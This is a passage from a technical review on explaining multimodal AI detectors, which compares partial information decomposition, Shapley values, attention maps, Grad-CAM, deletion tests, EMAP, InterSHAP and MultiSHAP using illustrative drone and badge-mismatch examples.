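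In the office-door example, only one division is possible if no part can be negative. Each input alone supplies 0 bits, so the redundancy and both unique parts must be 0 and the synergy must be 1 bit. The division is ambiguous in a less extreme case. Suppose the depot tests a system on clips in which the camera detects a moving object half the time and the microphone independently picks up a whine half the time. A clip counts as a threat only when both occur. Each sensor alone then supplies 0.311 bits, and the pair supplies 0.811 bits. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares published definitions of redundancy on this case, and the three equations give the remaining parts for each redundancy value.

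| Definition of redundancy | Redundancy | Unique to camera | Unique to microphone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

For the same recordings, a vendor who used BROJA could tell the guard that the camera contributes no information of its own, while a competitor who used Hi-Fi could say that the sensors share none. Van Santen and colleagues point out that the three measured quantities do not show whether the 0.311 bits from each sensor have the same content.

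Liang and colleagues adopted the BROJA definition, named after its inventors' initials. It defines redundancy as the largest value of *R* − *S* across all hypothetical relationships between the two sensors that leave each sensor's own relationship with the threat unchanged. The redundancy and the unique parts therefore depend only on each sensor's own relationship with the threat.

BROJA therefore assigns the depot's sensors A and B the same redundancy and the same unique parts whether their false alarms are independent or largely shared, as long as each sensor's own error rates stay the same. Only the synergy differs, and it is higher when the sensors err independently. High redundancy under this definition doesn't indicate whether the sensors share false alarms, though an operator might take it as a warning that they do.

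*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus, partly because sensible requirements contradict one another. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) contains an early proof of such a conflict, which needs three sources. Suppose two unrelated sensors each report yes or no with equal probability, a third reports yes exactly when the first two differ, and the target is the complete set of readings. Each sensor supplies 1 bit about the target. Any two sensors are independent, so it seems natural to say that no two share information, and that the total is therefore 3 bits. But any two readings determine the third, so there are only 2 bits to divide, and some part has to be negative. Liardi and colleagues describe definitions that accept negative parts and treat them as misinformation.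 Other definitions give up a different requirement.

Adding modalities also increases the number of parts, from 4 with two modalities to 18 with three and 166 with four. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) analyses three modalities in pairs, because the two-source theory does not extend to three directly or uniquely. A detector with a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver would then need three separate analyses, and all three could miss a pattern that depends on every sensor.

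### Equal shares, different detectors

Mutual information is an average over many recordings, while the guard wants to know about the alert on the screen. The usual tool for a single prediction is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. (SHAP, one of the methods that Eriksson and Grov showed to security analysts, takes its name from it.) With modalities as the players, the rule gives each one the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. If *v* stands for the model's score when it receives only the modalities in brackets, the camera's Shapley value is

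$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C) - v(\text{none})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C,M) - v(M)]$$

The microphone's is the same with the letters exchanged, and the two always add up to the total change in the score. The interaction is what remains of that change after subtracting what each modality adds alone:

$$\text{interaction} = v(C,M) - v(C) - v(M) + v(\text{none})$$

The scores in the next table are *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a threat, where the odds are the probability of a threat divided by the probability of no threat. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% probability, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Both detectors are invented.

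| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No input | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) |
| Camera only | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) |
| Microphone only | −1 (27%) | −3 (5%) |
| Both | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) |
| Shapley value of each modality | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | 0 | 4 |

A screen with only the final score and the Shapley values would show 88%, camera 3 and microphone 3 for both detectors. Suppose the guard notices headlights shining into the lens and disregards the camera. Subtracting the camera's 3 from the score of 2 leaves −1, or 27%. That is correct for Detector 1. In Detector 2, the microphone alone supports a score of only −3, or 5%, because most of the evidence came from the sound and the image occurring together. A guard might well point another camera at the trees if the chance of a drone is 27%, but dismiss the alert if it is 5%.

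Other detectors would produce the same screen. A third might have log-odds of +1 with either sensor alone and still +2 with both. Each modality again has a Shapley value of 3, but the interaction is −4, and disregarding the camera leaves a probability of 73%. A mismatch detector at the office door, with log-odds of −4 for everything except the full input, would also give Shapley values of 3 and 3, with an interaction of 6. The Shapley calculation splits the interaction equally between the two modalities, so nobody can recover it from their shares.

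Removing a sensor and measuring the drop in log-odds would distinguish the detectors. The drop is 5 for either sensor in Detector 2, compared with 3 in Detector 1. But the two drops in Detector 2 add up to 10, although both sensors together raise the score by only 6, because each drop includes the full interaction. The drops show what could happen to the score if one sensor is wrong, and should not be displayed as each sensor's share of it.

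For classifiers of images with text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports what each modality adds alone and lists their interaction separately. This method would give 3, 3 and 0 for Detector 1 and 1, 1 and 4 for Detector 2. For display, the paper drops the plus and minus signs from such numbers and converts each to a percentage of the total. That would be risky at the depot, where a camera that lowers the score could get the same bar as one that raises it.

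The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. If an engineer applies the same formula to Detector 1's probabilities instead of its log-odds, the interaction is 0.36 rather than 0. Log-odds are the more natural choice for alerts because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add on a log scale. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) similarly uses the logarithm of the risk for models that predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. Converting it back to risk would have introduced a multiplication that the model had not learned. The paper's formula also halves the interaction, so comparing its numbers with those from other papers requires care.

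A model with no interaction between its inputs can still count the same evidence twice. The late-fusion detector that Lee and colleagues built only adds weighted outputs, so its interaction in log-odds is exactly zero. "Camera 3, microphone 3" would describe such a model accurately even if one low helicopter had fooled both sensors. A model that only adds a badge score to a face score can't detect a mismatch between the two unless its designers first compute whether they match.

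### What stands in for a missing sensor

All of these calculations need a score for "microphone only", but a fused model trained on both sensors takes data from both. The software therefore has to replace the camera image with something else, such as zeros, an average image, or frames from another night. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 existing explanation methods differ in how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the result, so two vendors can both claim to have "removed the camera" and mean different things.

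Suppose the scores for Detector 2 came from replacing each missing input with a recording of an ordinary quiet night. An engineer repeats the test with a black frame and digital silence, neither of which was in the model's training data. The score with both real inputs is still +2, but the others are now −1 with no input, −2 with the camera only and 0 with the microphone only. The camera's Shapley value falls from 3 to 0.5, the microphone's falls from 3 to 2.5, and the interaction falls from 4 to 3. On the guard's screen, the alert would now appear to come mostly from the microphone rather than equally from both sensors.

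Swift and colleagues found a comparable effect in a trained model. Interaction made up 3.03% of the measured contributions when they replaced a missing modality with its average, 3.51% when they used another patient's data, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the jump to zeros being unlike anything in the real data, and they therefore advise treating high interaction figures from other studies with suspicion. *SHAPE* (2022) describes a related problem. When every modality is blank, the model returns one fixed prediction, which can depend on accidents of training such as the random numbers it started from.

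An explanation can also miss evidence that is recorded as zero. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that replacing an input with zero changes nothing if the input is already zero, so its attribution is always zero. Suppose someone walks through the office door without presenting a badge, and the log records this as 0. The missing badge may be the best reason for the alert, but the explanation would attribute none of the alert to it.

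Replacing an input with an average or a real recording also causes problems. An average of day and night images resembles neither. A randomly chosen recording can pair a midday image with midnight sound, and the model may respond to the odd combination. If the engineer instead picks sound that usually accompanies the image, a picture of a drone will tend to be paired with a drone's whine, and the sound's contribution will be attributed to the camera. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the choice of replacement strongly influences attributions and that a neutral one may not exist. Silence, for example, is not neutral at a depot beside a motorway, where it probably means the microphone is broken.

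Some researchers respond by reporting more than one answer. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) gives results for two replacements because the results disagree under one method of filling gaps in patients' records. The method in *Which Modality Decides?* can average over several replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them but still depends on which ones the researchers chose.

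For alerts, it would make sense to choose the replacement input based on what the operator doubts. A guard who suspects that the speck is a bird needs the score with an ordinary night image in place of the current one, while a guard who suspects a dead microphone needs the score with the signal a dead microphone sends. The screen should name the comparison, for example "5% with an ordinary night image", because "microphone only: 5%" suggests that the model was run on the microphone alone, which is impossible with this model.

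### Do separate explanations mislead?

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop relying on methods that explain each modality separately. In its main example, a model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. An image method produces a heat map over cloudy areas of the lungs, and a text method highlights "cough". Both explanations look plausible to a clinician, but they would look the same whether the model combined the two inputs or ignored the X-ray because "cough" often accompanied pneumonia in its training data. A clinician could wrongly conclude that the model had confirmed the diagnosis on the X-ray.

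Agarwal extends the criticism of gate values to attention weights, which many models use to set how much each part of the input feeds into later steps. He notes that masking a region with a high weight may leave the prediction unchanged. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that heat maps can look convincing when a model effectively relies on one modality. One reason is that software often colours a heat map relative to its own strongest point, no matter how little the image as a whole affects the score.

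He proposes three requirements for multimodal explanations:

- **Modality influence.** If replacing a modality changes the model's output a lot, the explanation for that modality must change a lot too. Agarwal names this after Clive Granger, the economist who tested whether one series of data helps to predict another.
- **Synergistic faithfulness.** If the model receives only the highlighted parts of a modality, with the other modalities intact, its output should stay nearly the same. If it loses those parts, its output should change substantially.
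- **Unified stability.** A small change in one modality should cause only a small change in that modality's explanation and in the explanations of the others.

These would catch some bad explanations, but the formulas are weaker than Agarwal wants. His inequality for modality influence sets only a minimum for how much the explanation must change. When the model ignores the X-ray, the output doesn't change, so the minimum is zero or less, and a vivid heat map over the lungs passes. Agarwal says the explanation should then show no influence, but that would also require a maximum.

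The faithfulness tests alter one modality at a time, so they can miss a relationship between modalities. In the office door example, the model still detects the mismatch from only the highlighted badge number and the full face image, but it can't when the badge number is removed. The same holds for the face, so two separate highlights pass both tests even though neither shows that the face and the badge disagree. Agarwal's definition of a multimodal explanation requires the joint influence of the modalities, but a test for it would need something like the interaction term.

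The stability requirement can also conflict with faithfulness. Agarwal illustrates the requirement with a slightly altered photograph of a dog and a bicycle. The model's caption stayed the same, but the concepts offered as its explanation changed, with "memes" moving above "puppy", which is clearly a fault in the explanation. But the formulas also cover small changes that alter the model's output. If a few grains of dust on the lens raise a drone detector's output from 20% to 90%, a faithful explanation should change sharply, and the guard would want to know about that change.

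Swift and colleagues offer the main reply to Agarwal's position, though they don't address him directly. They argue that if a model is additive, explanations for each modality "remain valid independently", and that interactions made up only about 3% to 5% of the contributions in their own models. Algebraically, they are partly right. When the interaction is zero, the camera adds the same amount whatever the microphone picks up, so one number per modality fully describes the division, as it does for Detector 1.

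But a number per modality differs from a heat map per modality. A model that uses the word "cough" and not the X-ray is additive, since the image adds zero with or without the text, yet the heat map still misleads. Agarwal's best-known example therefore doesn't involve interactions, and the scores "text 6, image 0" would expose the shortcut. The office door and Detector 2 are the cases that require a third number for the interaction.

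An average interaction close to zero also doesn't show which case the guard is facing. Swift and colleagues' averages hid large differences between patients, and an average over a depot's recordings would mostly reflect quiet nights. The interaction has to be calculated for the alert itself. With two modalities, this takes four runs of the model. Swift and colleagues' 2,300 runs took about three minutes on an ordinary graphics card, although their models worked on data that other networks had already summarised.

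Instead of dividing the prediction, a vendor could also show the scores themselves, such as "88% with both sensors, 5% with an ordinary night image, 5% with ordinary night sound". The guard could then see how much a doubt about the image or the sound matters without knowing what a Shapley value is. Three modalities would produce eight scores and six would produce 64, so a designer would have to choose a few to show. None of these papers tested such a display on people who handle alerts.

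## Tests of explanation methods on trained multimodal models

Engineers can explain a fused alert with several post hoc methods, and researchers have tested the main ones on trained models. Most of these tests used photographs with text, and several used images alone, so they provide only indirect evidence about detectors that combine a camera with a microphone or radar.

### Attention maps and Grad-CAM

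Many current models contain *attention layers*, which represent each part of the input as a weighted average of features from other parts. An *attention map* displays these weights, for example as bright areas on a video frame. Making one takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights. Kibria and colleagues found that attention-based explanations were the most common kind in the 55 studies they reviewed. Their search was biased towards this result, because they looked for attention-based models and left out studies that only tested a model by removing parts of it.

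Agarwal pointed out that a high weight does not necessarily mean a large influence. Suppose a drone detector averages two moments of sound that contain the same whine. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same average as 0.1 and 0.9, so the score is identical, but maps of the two sets of weights point the guard to different moments.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found the same problem in models that process text. Attention weights often did not correlate with how strongly the output reacted to small changes in each word, and very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the prediction often stayed the same when Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to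 zero, although words with the highest weights generally mattered more than words with the lowest. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found that the alternative weights were hard to train and performed less reliably than the learned ones, as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) report. They also found that a simpler network did better when given the learned weights, so the weights had captured something useful about the words. Both sides can be right, because learned weights may reflect which inputs tend to be informative without showing what would happen to this alert if one of them were missing, which is what the guard needs to know.

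*Grad-CAM* produces a heat map from gradients, which measure how quickly the score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. Image networks often end with a coarse grid of features, such as the 7 by 7 grids that Sakellariou and colleagues fused. Grad-CAM averages each feature's gradient over the grid and uses the average as that feature's weight. It then adds up the weighted features in each cell, discards negative totals and stretches the grid over the picture. This requires one run of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradients, which together usually take a fraction of a second.

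Grad-CAM's heat map is coarse. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, much wider than a distant drone. Grad-CAM also discards negative totals, so the guard can't see evidence against a drone, such as flapping wings. In *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021) described Grad-CAM as the common choice for multimodal models at the time, but warned that such maps do not establish whether a model uses the correct region.

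A heat map can still help a guard find a speck on a large screen, but it is much better at showing where to look than why the system raised the alert. Attention weights between modalities are similarly limited, because they don't reliably show how much the modalities interact. In one of the brain tumour models that Swift and colleagues tested, attention weights had a correlation of only 0.12 with the measured interaction.

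### Deletion tests

Researchers often check a heat map with a *deletion test*. At the depot, software would divide the camera image into 49 squares, black out the map's highest-ranked square, run the detector again, and repeat with the next square. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.30 after three squares, those squares contain evidence that the model uses. If the same drop takes 25 squares, the map is probably no better than a random ranking. Researchers usually summarize the result as the area under the curve of scores, where lower is better. An *insertion test* starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked squares first, so a higher area is better.

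*GLIMPSE* (2025) reports such tests for vision-language models, which process images and text. Deletion scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 for raw attention, from 0.78 to 0.95 for Grad-CAM, and from 0.90 to 0.98 for *attention rollout*, which combines the weights of successive layers. Maps of the regions that people attended to scored between 0.59 and 0.85, which was lower, and therefore better, than all three methods in every comparison. Those maps contain no information about the model, so a vendor's heat map should at least outperform them.

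The ranking of explanation methods changes with the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested image-only models on 594 samples. Attention rollout on a small transformer (a network built from attention layers) had less than half the deletion score of Grad-CAM on two families of convolutional networks, an older design. Lower deletion scores are better. The two methods ran on different models, so part of the gap may arise because the transformer loses confidence more easily when pixels are removed. But the paper's further tests suggest that access to the attention weights also helped, so attention maps are not always the weaker choice.

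A more tightly focused heatmap can also be less faithful to the model. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images. Grad-CAM++ highlighted compact areas around the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the background. When the model received only the highlighted area, its confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. The model had used the whole hand, including parts that Grad-CAM++ left out. A tight red box around the depot's speck could similarly hide that the detector also relies on the tree line.

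The main weakness of deletion tests is that the altered images may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A black square covering a bird above the trees might look like a drone to the detector and raise the score. A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost evidence it relied on or may be reacting to the square itself. The test also favours explanation methods that work by blacking out regions, since both measure how the model reacts to the same unnatural change.

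Some researchers reduce the problem by removing only a small part of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results after removing 10%, 20% and 30%, before large masks dominate the outcome. *Saliency-R1* (2026) removes 5%, 15% and 30%. On one set of photographs, its method beat the next best by 5.5% at the smallest level but only 2.6% at the largest, so a published lead can depend on how much of the image researchers remove. At the depot, replacing a square with the same square from an ordinary night would be more realistic than painting it black, although the edges might still look odd.

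Like Agarwal's tests, deletion tests on fused detectors can miss an interaction between modalities if they alter only one modality at a time. With Detector 2 from the previous section, replacing the speck with empty sky lowers the score from 88% to 5% while the whine continues, but only from 5% to 2% with ordinary sound. Running the test once with each sound would reveal the interaction but take twice as much computation.

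The evaluations that Kibria and colleagues found inconsistent also rarely considered how people take in different kinds of data. Researchers often did not use datasets systematically to assess explanations, so the review had to group the datasets by the task they were originally made for. The evidence is also thinner than the count of 55 studies suggests, because about 31% of them processed several versions of a single source, such as a satellite image and its frequency content, and some of the others covered text generators. A buyer comparing two "explainable" detectors is therefore unlikely to find comparable results. It would help to ask each vendor for the same deletion test, with the same replacement image and a random map for comparison.

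### Removing a whole modality

The simplest test for a fused alert is the one already described for the depot's audio, which is to replace all the data from one sensor and run the model again. The test requires one extra run per sensor and shows, for example, whether the model would still raise the alert if the camera were wrong. The guard can act on the result directly, although the result depends on what replaces the camera image.

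An engineer can also train a separate model on sound alone. This tests whether the site needs a camera, because the new model can learn to make the most of the sound. It does not show how the installed detector uses the camera. That detector might fail without the camera even if the new model would do nearly as well.

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) report that their best model for classifying the intent behind Instagram posts scored 91.3 using both pictures and text, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model trained on the text alone scored 89.9. They also cite a model that reached 44.3% accuracy on VQA 2.0 without the pictures, although this set of questions about photographs was designed to make models use them. Most of a fused model's accuracy may therefore come from one of its two inputs.

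Removing inputs can also test a detector that writes its own explanation. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks a vision-language model which answer it would give with a different set of inputs, then supplies those inputs and compares the answers. If a system at the depot wrote "I would still report a drone without the microphone", an engineer could replace the sound and check whether the system still reported one. The paper makes no claim about the model's internal reasoning, but a correct prediction of the model's behaviour would be enough for a guard deciding whether a faulty microphone matters.

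### EMAP and the missing interaction

Hessel and Lee developed *EMAP* (empirical multimodally-additive function projection) to test whether a detector needs the combination of both sensors to be accurate, which removing one sensor does not show. EMAP takes a trained model and *N* test recordings, and produces the scores of the closest additive model, in which each modality's contribution does not depend on the other.

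The method first runs the detector on every image with every sound, including pairs that never occurred together. For each image it averages the scores over all sounds, and for each sound it averages the scores over all images. The additive score of a recording with image *c* and sound *m* is then the image's average plus the sound's average minus the overall average:

$$\hat f(c_i,m_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(c_i,m_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(c_j,m_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(c_j,m_k)$$

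Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model comes closer to the original scores than the additive version does, measured by squared error over all the pairs. If the additive version is as accurate as the original, the interaction did not improve accuracy on that test.

Suppose an engineer tests Detector 2 with two recordings, one of an ordinary night and one of a drone. The detector's scores for the four pairings of image and sound average −2. Pairings with the drone image average −0.5 and those with the ordinary image average −3.5, and the same holds for the sounds. The additive score for the drone image with the drone sound is therefore −0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = +1.

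| Image | Sound | Detector 2 | Additive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | Ordinary night | −4 (2%) | −5 (1%) |
| Drone | Ordinary night | −3 (5%) | −2 (12%) |
| Ordinary night | Drone | −3 (5%) | −2 (12%) |
| Drone | Drone | +2 (88%) | +1 (73%) |

If the detector reports a drone whenever the probability exceeds 50%, both versions make the same four decisions. They also rank the four cases in the same order, so tests based on accuracy or ranking show no difference between them. The accuracy-based test is correct that these decisions don't require the interaction. But the interaction accounts for 4 of the 6 points by which the full evidence raises the score. A score-based test correctly measures this large contribution, which a guard who doubts the camera needs to know about.

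The outcome also depends on the threshold. With the depot's threshold of 0.80, the original detector raises an alert at 88%, but the additive version, at 73%, does not. The mix of test recordings matters even more. If only 1 recording in 1,000 contains a drone, the same calculation gives the drone an additive score of about −2, or 12%, because the averages come almost entirely from ordinary nights. At a 50% threshold, the additive version misses the drone whenever drones appear in fewer than about 29% of the recordings. With 1 drone in 1,000 recordings, the additive version would miss every drone, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, so engineers who use EMAP on rare threats should count missed threats separately.

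If the detector at the office door gives +2 when badge and face disagree and −4 when they agree, however, the additive version gives −1 in all four cases and never raises an alert. Hessel and Lee show that additive models can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs. The exceptions are this mismatch rule ("exactly one is true") and its opposite. But when Hessel and Lee sampled more than 5 million random logical rules with three yes-or-no features in each modality, they found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly.

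The first test was whether EMAP lowers accuracy when a task requires an interaction. On artificial data that required one, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. The LXMERT model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, both of which are balanced sets of questions about pictures.

The researchers then tested seven tasks that were not designed to require interactions, using posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. In six of them, the best model lost almost no performance when reduced to its additive version. On a Twitter sentiment task, for example, a model capable of learning interactions reached 80.9% accuracy and a simple additive model reached 76.1%. The additive version of the better model still reached 80.7%, so its advantage came mostly from better use of each modality, although many researchers would have credited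 it to interactions. The only noticeable loss was in classifying how a tweet's image relates to its text, where the F-score fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

This finding dates from 2020, when models were much weaker than today's. Hessel and Lee suggested that models might need more training data, or to be better at handling each modality, before they could learn useful interactions. The finding shows that a fused detector outperforming simpler ones is poor evidence that it has learned interactions between its sensors, though it does not show that drone detectors are additive.

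### InterSHAP and the size of the interaction

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced *InterSHAP*, which measures interaction from a model's scores without using the correct answers. For two modalities, it calculates the interaction and each modality's separate contribution from the same four runs as in the previous section, ignores plus and minus signs, and reports the interaction as a percentage of the total. For Detector 2, the separate contributions are 1 and 1 and the interaction is 4, so InterSHAP is 4 out of 6, or 67%. For Detector 1, which is additive, it is 0%.

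The formula that Swift and colleagues print halves the interaction and gives only 25% for Detector 2. It divides 2 by a total that also includes both Shapley values of 3, even though these already contain the interaction. If they used this formula for their results, their figures of 3% to 5% would be roughly 6% to 10% on the original scale, provided most contributions point in the same direction, so the interaction would still be small.

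Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial datasets of 20,000 samples, each with two modalities of about 100 numbers. They also calculated how much EMAP reduced the model's F-score.

| Where the answer lies | InterSHAP | Loss of F-score under EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.2% | 0 |
| Only in the combination | 98.0% | 43.5 points |
| In both modalities | 38.6% | 1.8 points |
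| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% | 0.6 points |

The last two rows show the same split as the depot calculation. When both modalities contain the answer, the model mixes them although either one would be enough. With random data, the model has nothing real to learn, but interactions still make up more than half of its behaviour. A high InterSHAP figure therefore does not mean a detector has found a meaningful relation between sound and image.

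A low average can also be misleading. The version of InterSHAP for whole datasets averages the interactions before dropping their signs. Suppose hearing and seeing an object together adds 4 to the score for drones and subtracts 4 for helicopters, and a test contains equal numbers of both. The interactions cancel, and the dataset figure is zero. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this averaging to avoid inflated scores, and they recommend a separate calculation for individual cases. In the data with the answer in both modalities, the interactions' share averaged 37.3% per case, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

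The measure also becomes harder to interpret with three sensors, because it handles interactions in pairs. Its formula gives 75% for a detector whose score rises only when a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver all show signs of a drone, although that score depends entirely on the combination. In Wenderoth and colleagues' tests where all the information was in the combination of modalities, the measure fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four.

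On real data, the shares are usually much lower. In *MSCR*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models of audio and video, which are closer to a drone detector's inputs than captioned pictures are. *InfMasking* (2026) covers hateful memes, and *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) covers humour and hospital data. All three compare a baseline with a training method that encourages interactions.

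| Task and dataset | InterSHAP, baseline | InterSHAP, new training method |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in audio and video (CREMA-D) | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Events in audio and video (AVE) | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Actions in audio and video (UCF101) | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| Hateful memes (MUTE) | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| Hateful memes (MAMI) | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Hospital data (MIMIC) | 1.3% | 2.5% |

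In the three audio and video tasks, Chen and colleagues also report accuracy gains of 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. They looked separately at cases where the model's audio and video predictors were both wrong. On the emotion task, with one type of network, the fused prediction was right in 18.4% of these cases after the new training, up from 10.1%. This is a useful test for an alarm because it shows how often combining sensors corrects a decision that each sensor alone would get wrong. But it doesn't prove that the sensors interact in the model. Detector 1 only adds the evidence from its two sensors, yet it gives a drone a 27% probability with either sensor alone and 88% with both.

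In the brain tumour study, Swift and colleagues found no sign that more interaction between modalities makes a better model. They compared four designs on data from 575 patients. The simplest put a random pair of patients in the correct order of survival 64% of the time, and the other three did so 81% to 82% of the time. Interactions made up 4.8% of the contributions in the simplest model and 3.0% to 4.5% in the others, with only 3.7% even in a design that multiplies the features of the two modalities.

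Four designs are too few to establish a general rule, and the simplest did worse than the published model it was meant to copy. The researchers also acknowledge that they prepared the image and gene features separately before combining them, which may have removed interactions that a jointly trained model would learn. The result shows largely additive behaviour in one medical case. A drone and its sound are linked much more directly in time and space than a tissue sample and a gene reading, so a detector at the fence may gain more from interactions.

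The percentage alone is of little use to a guard, because 67% of a large change in the score looks the same as 67% of a tiny one. The four scores behind it are more informative.

### MultiSHAP and pairs of details

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures interactions between small parts of two inputs. It was designed for images and text, and returns a grid with a positive or negative number for each pair of an image patch and a word. A positive number means that the two together raise the model's score by more than the sum of what each adds. In a detector with a camera and a microphone, the equivalent would be a link between a speck in the camera image and one band of the spectrogram, which would show which details support each other.

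An exact calculation is out of reach. Wang and Wang divide each image into 49 patches, so an image with an eight-word question has 57 parts. For each pair, the formula covers every possible selection of the other 55 parts, about 36 quadrillion in all. The software therefore samples:

1. It selects a random set of patches and words to keep, blacks out the other patches and replaces the other words with a neutral marker.
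2. For each patch and word that are both missing, it runs the model without them, with only the patch restored, with only the word restored, and with both restored.
3. It calculates the interaction from these four scores.
4. It repeats this for up to 128 random sets and averages the results for each pair.

With 57 parts, a random set leaves out both members of about 98 of the 392 pairs. Without shortcuts, 128 sets require running the model roughly 38,000 times.

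The printed procedure chooses every set with equal probability, so a typical run has about half of the picture blacked out. A true Shapley calculation gives equal weight to each set size, from almost nothing missing to almost everything missing. Wang and Wang say elsewhere that they balanced the set sizes, but it is unclear how this fits the printed procedure. Choosing all sets with equal probability estimates a related quantity called a Banzhaf interaction. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses a weighted form of it, because ordinary heat maps leave out interactions between image and text. With either quantity, black patches carry the same risk as in a deletion test.

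Wang and Wang applied MultiSHAP to 500 random samples from each of four datasets. They summarised each grid by the share of the total interaction strength that is positive. The average was 0.515 for general questions about photographs, 0.517 for diagnosing rare diseases from faces, and 0.558 and 0.537 for two sets of captioned photographs. These averages are hard to interpret because random noise around zero would also give about 0.5. Wang and Wang do not report the same calculation on a model with scrambled weights, which would show how much of the result is noise.

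The disease results are more encouraging. The average was 0.613 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which causes distinctive facial features, 0.591 for Noonan syndrome, and 0.543 for Angelman syndrome, where the face is less distinctive. One would expect this order if the model connects the diagnostic question with the face, although three diseases is a small sample.

Two examples show why a guard should not treat this ratio as a warning. When asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, the model correctly answered "no" with a ratio of 0.41. When asked about the colour of a bottle top, it answered "orange" instead of "white" with a ratio of 0.62, because the question interacted with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator. The grid of pairs may help an engineer find such a fault afterwards. But the paper defines the score it explains as the correct answer's score, while also calling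 that answer the predicted one. Nobody knows the correct answer during a live alert, so a detector would have to use the predicted answer. Wang and Wang also report no deletion test, so their claim of faithfulness rests mainly on examples that look reasonable.

### Computing time and triage time

The methods differ in cost by several orders of magnitude.

| Method | Model runs for two modalities | Question it can help to answer | Who could use it |
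|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | None beyond the prediction | Which parts did this layer combine? | Engineer |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | Where in the picture should I look? | Guard |
| Removing a modality | 1 extra per sensor | Would the alert survive if this sensor were wrong? | Guard |
| InterSHAP | 4 | How much of the score depends on the combination? | Supervisor or engineer |
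| MultiSHAP | Up to tens of thousands | Which details support each other? | Investigator or engineer |
| EMAP | 250,000 for 500 recordings | Does the detector need interactions to be accurate? | Buyer or engineer |

Wang and Wang measured 17.5 seconds per sample with 32 random sets and 70 seconds with 128, on a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip. The drone in the earlier example reaches the depot's fence after 40 seconds. An explanation using 32 sets would leave the guard 22 seconds to read a grid of several hundred numbers, while one using 128 would arrive 30 seconds after the drone reached the fence.

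By comparison, the total time that Swift and colleagues reported works out to about 0.3 seconds per patient for four runs. A detector that starts with raw video would take longer, but suitable hardware could process four runs at the same time. Swift and colleagues also tried a finer version that divided the tissue images into patches, but abandoned it because it needed more than 50,000 runs per patient.

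A security centre with the 3,832 alerts a day that Rastogi and colleagues cite would need almost 75 hours of computing a day to explain them all at 70 seconds per alert, or about 20 minutes at 0.3 seconds. Explaining only the alerts that analysts escalate would make the slower methods practical, but the explanations would come too late to help analysts decide which alerts to escalate.

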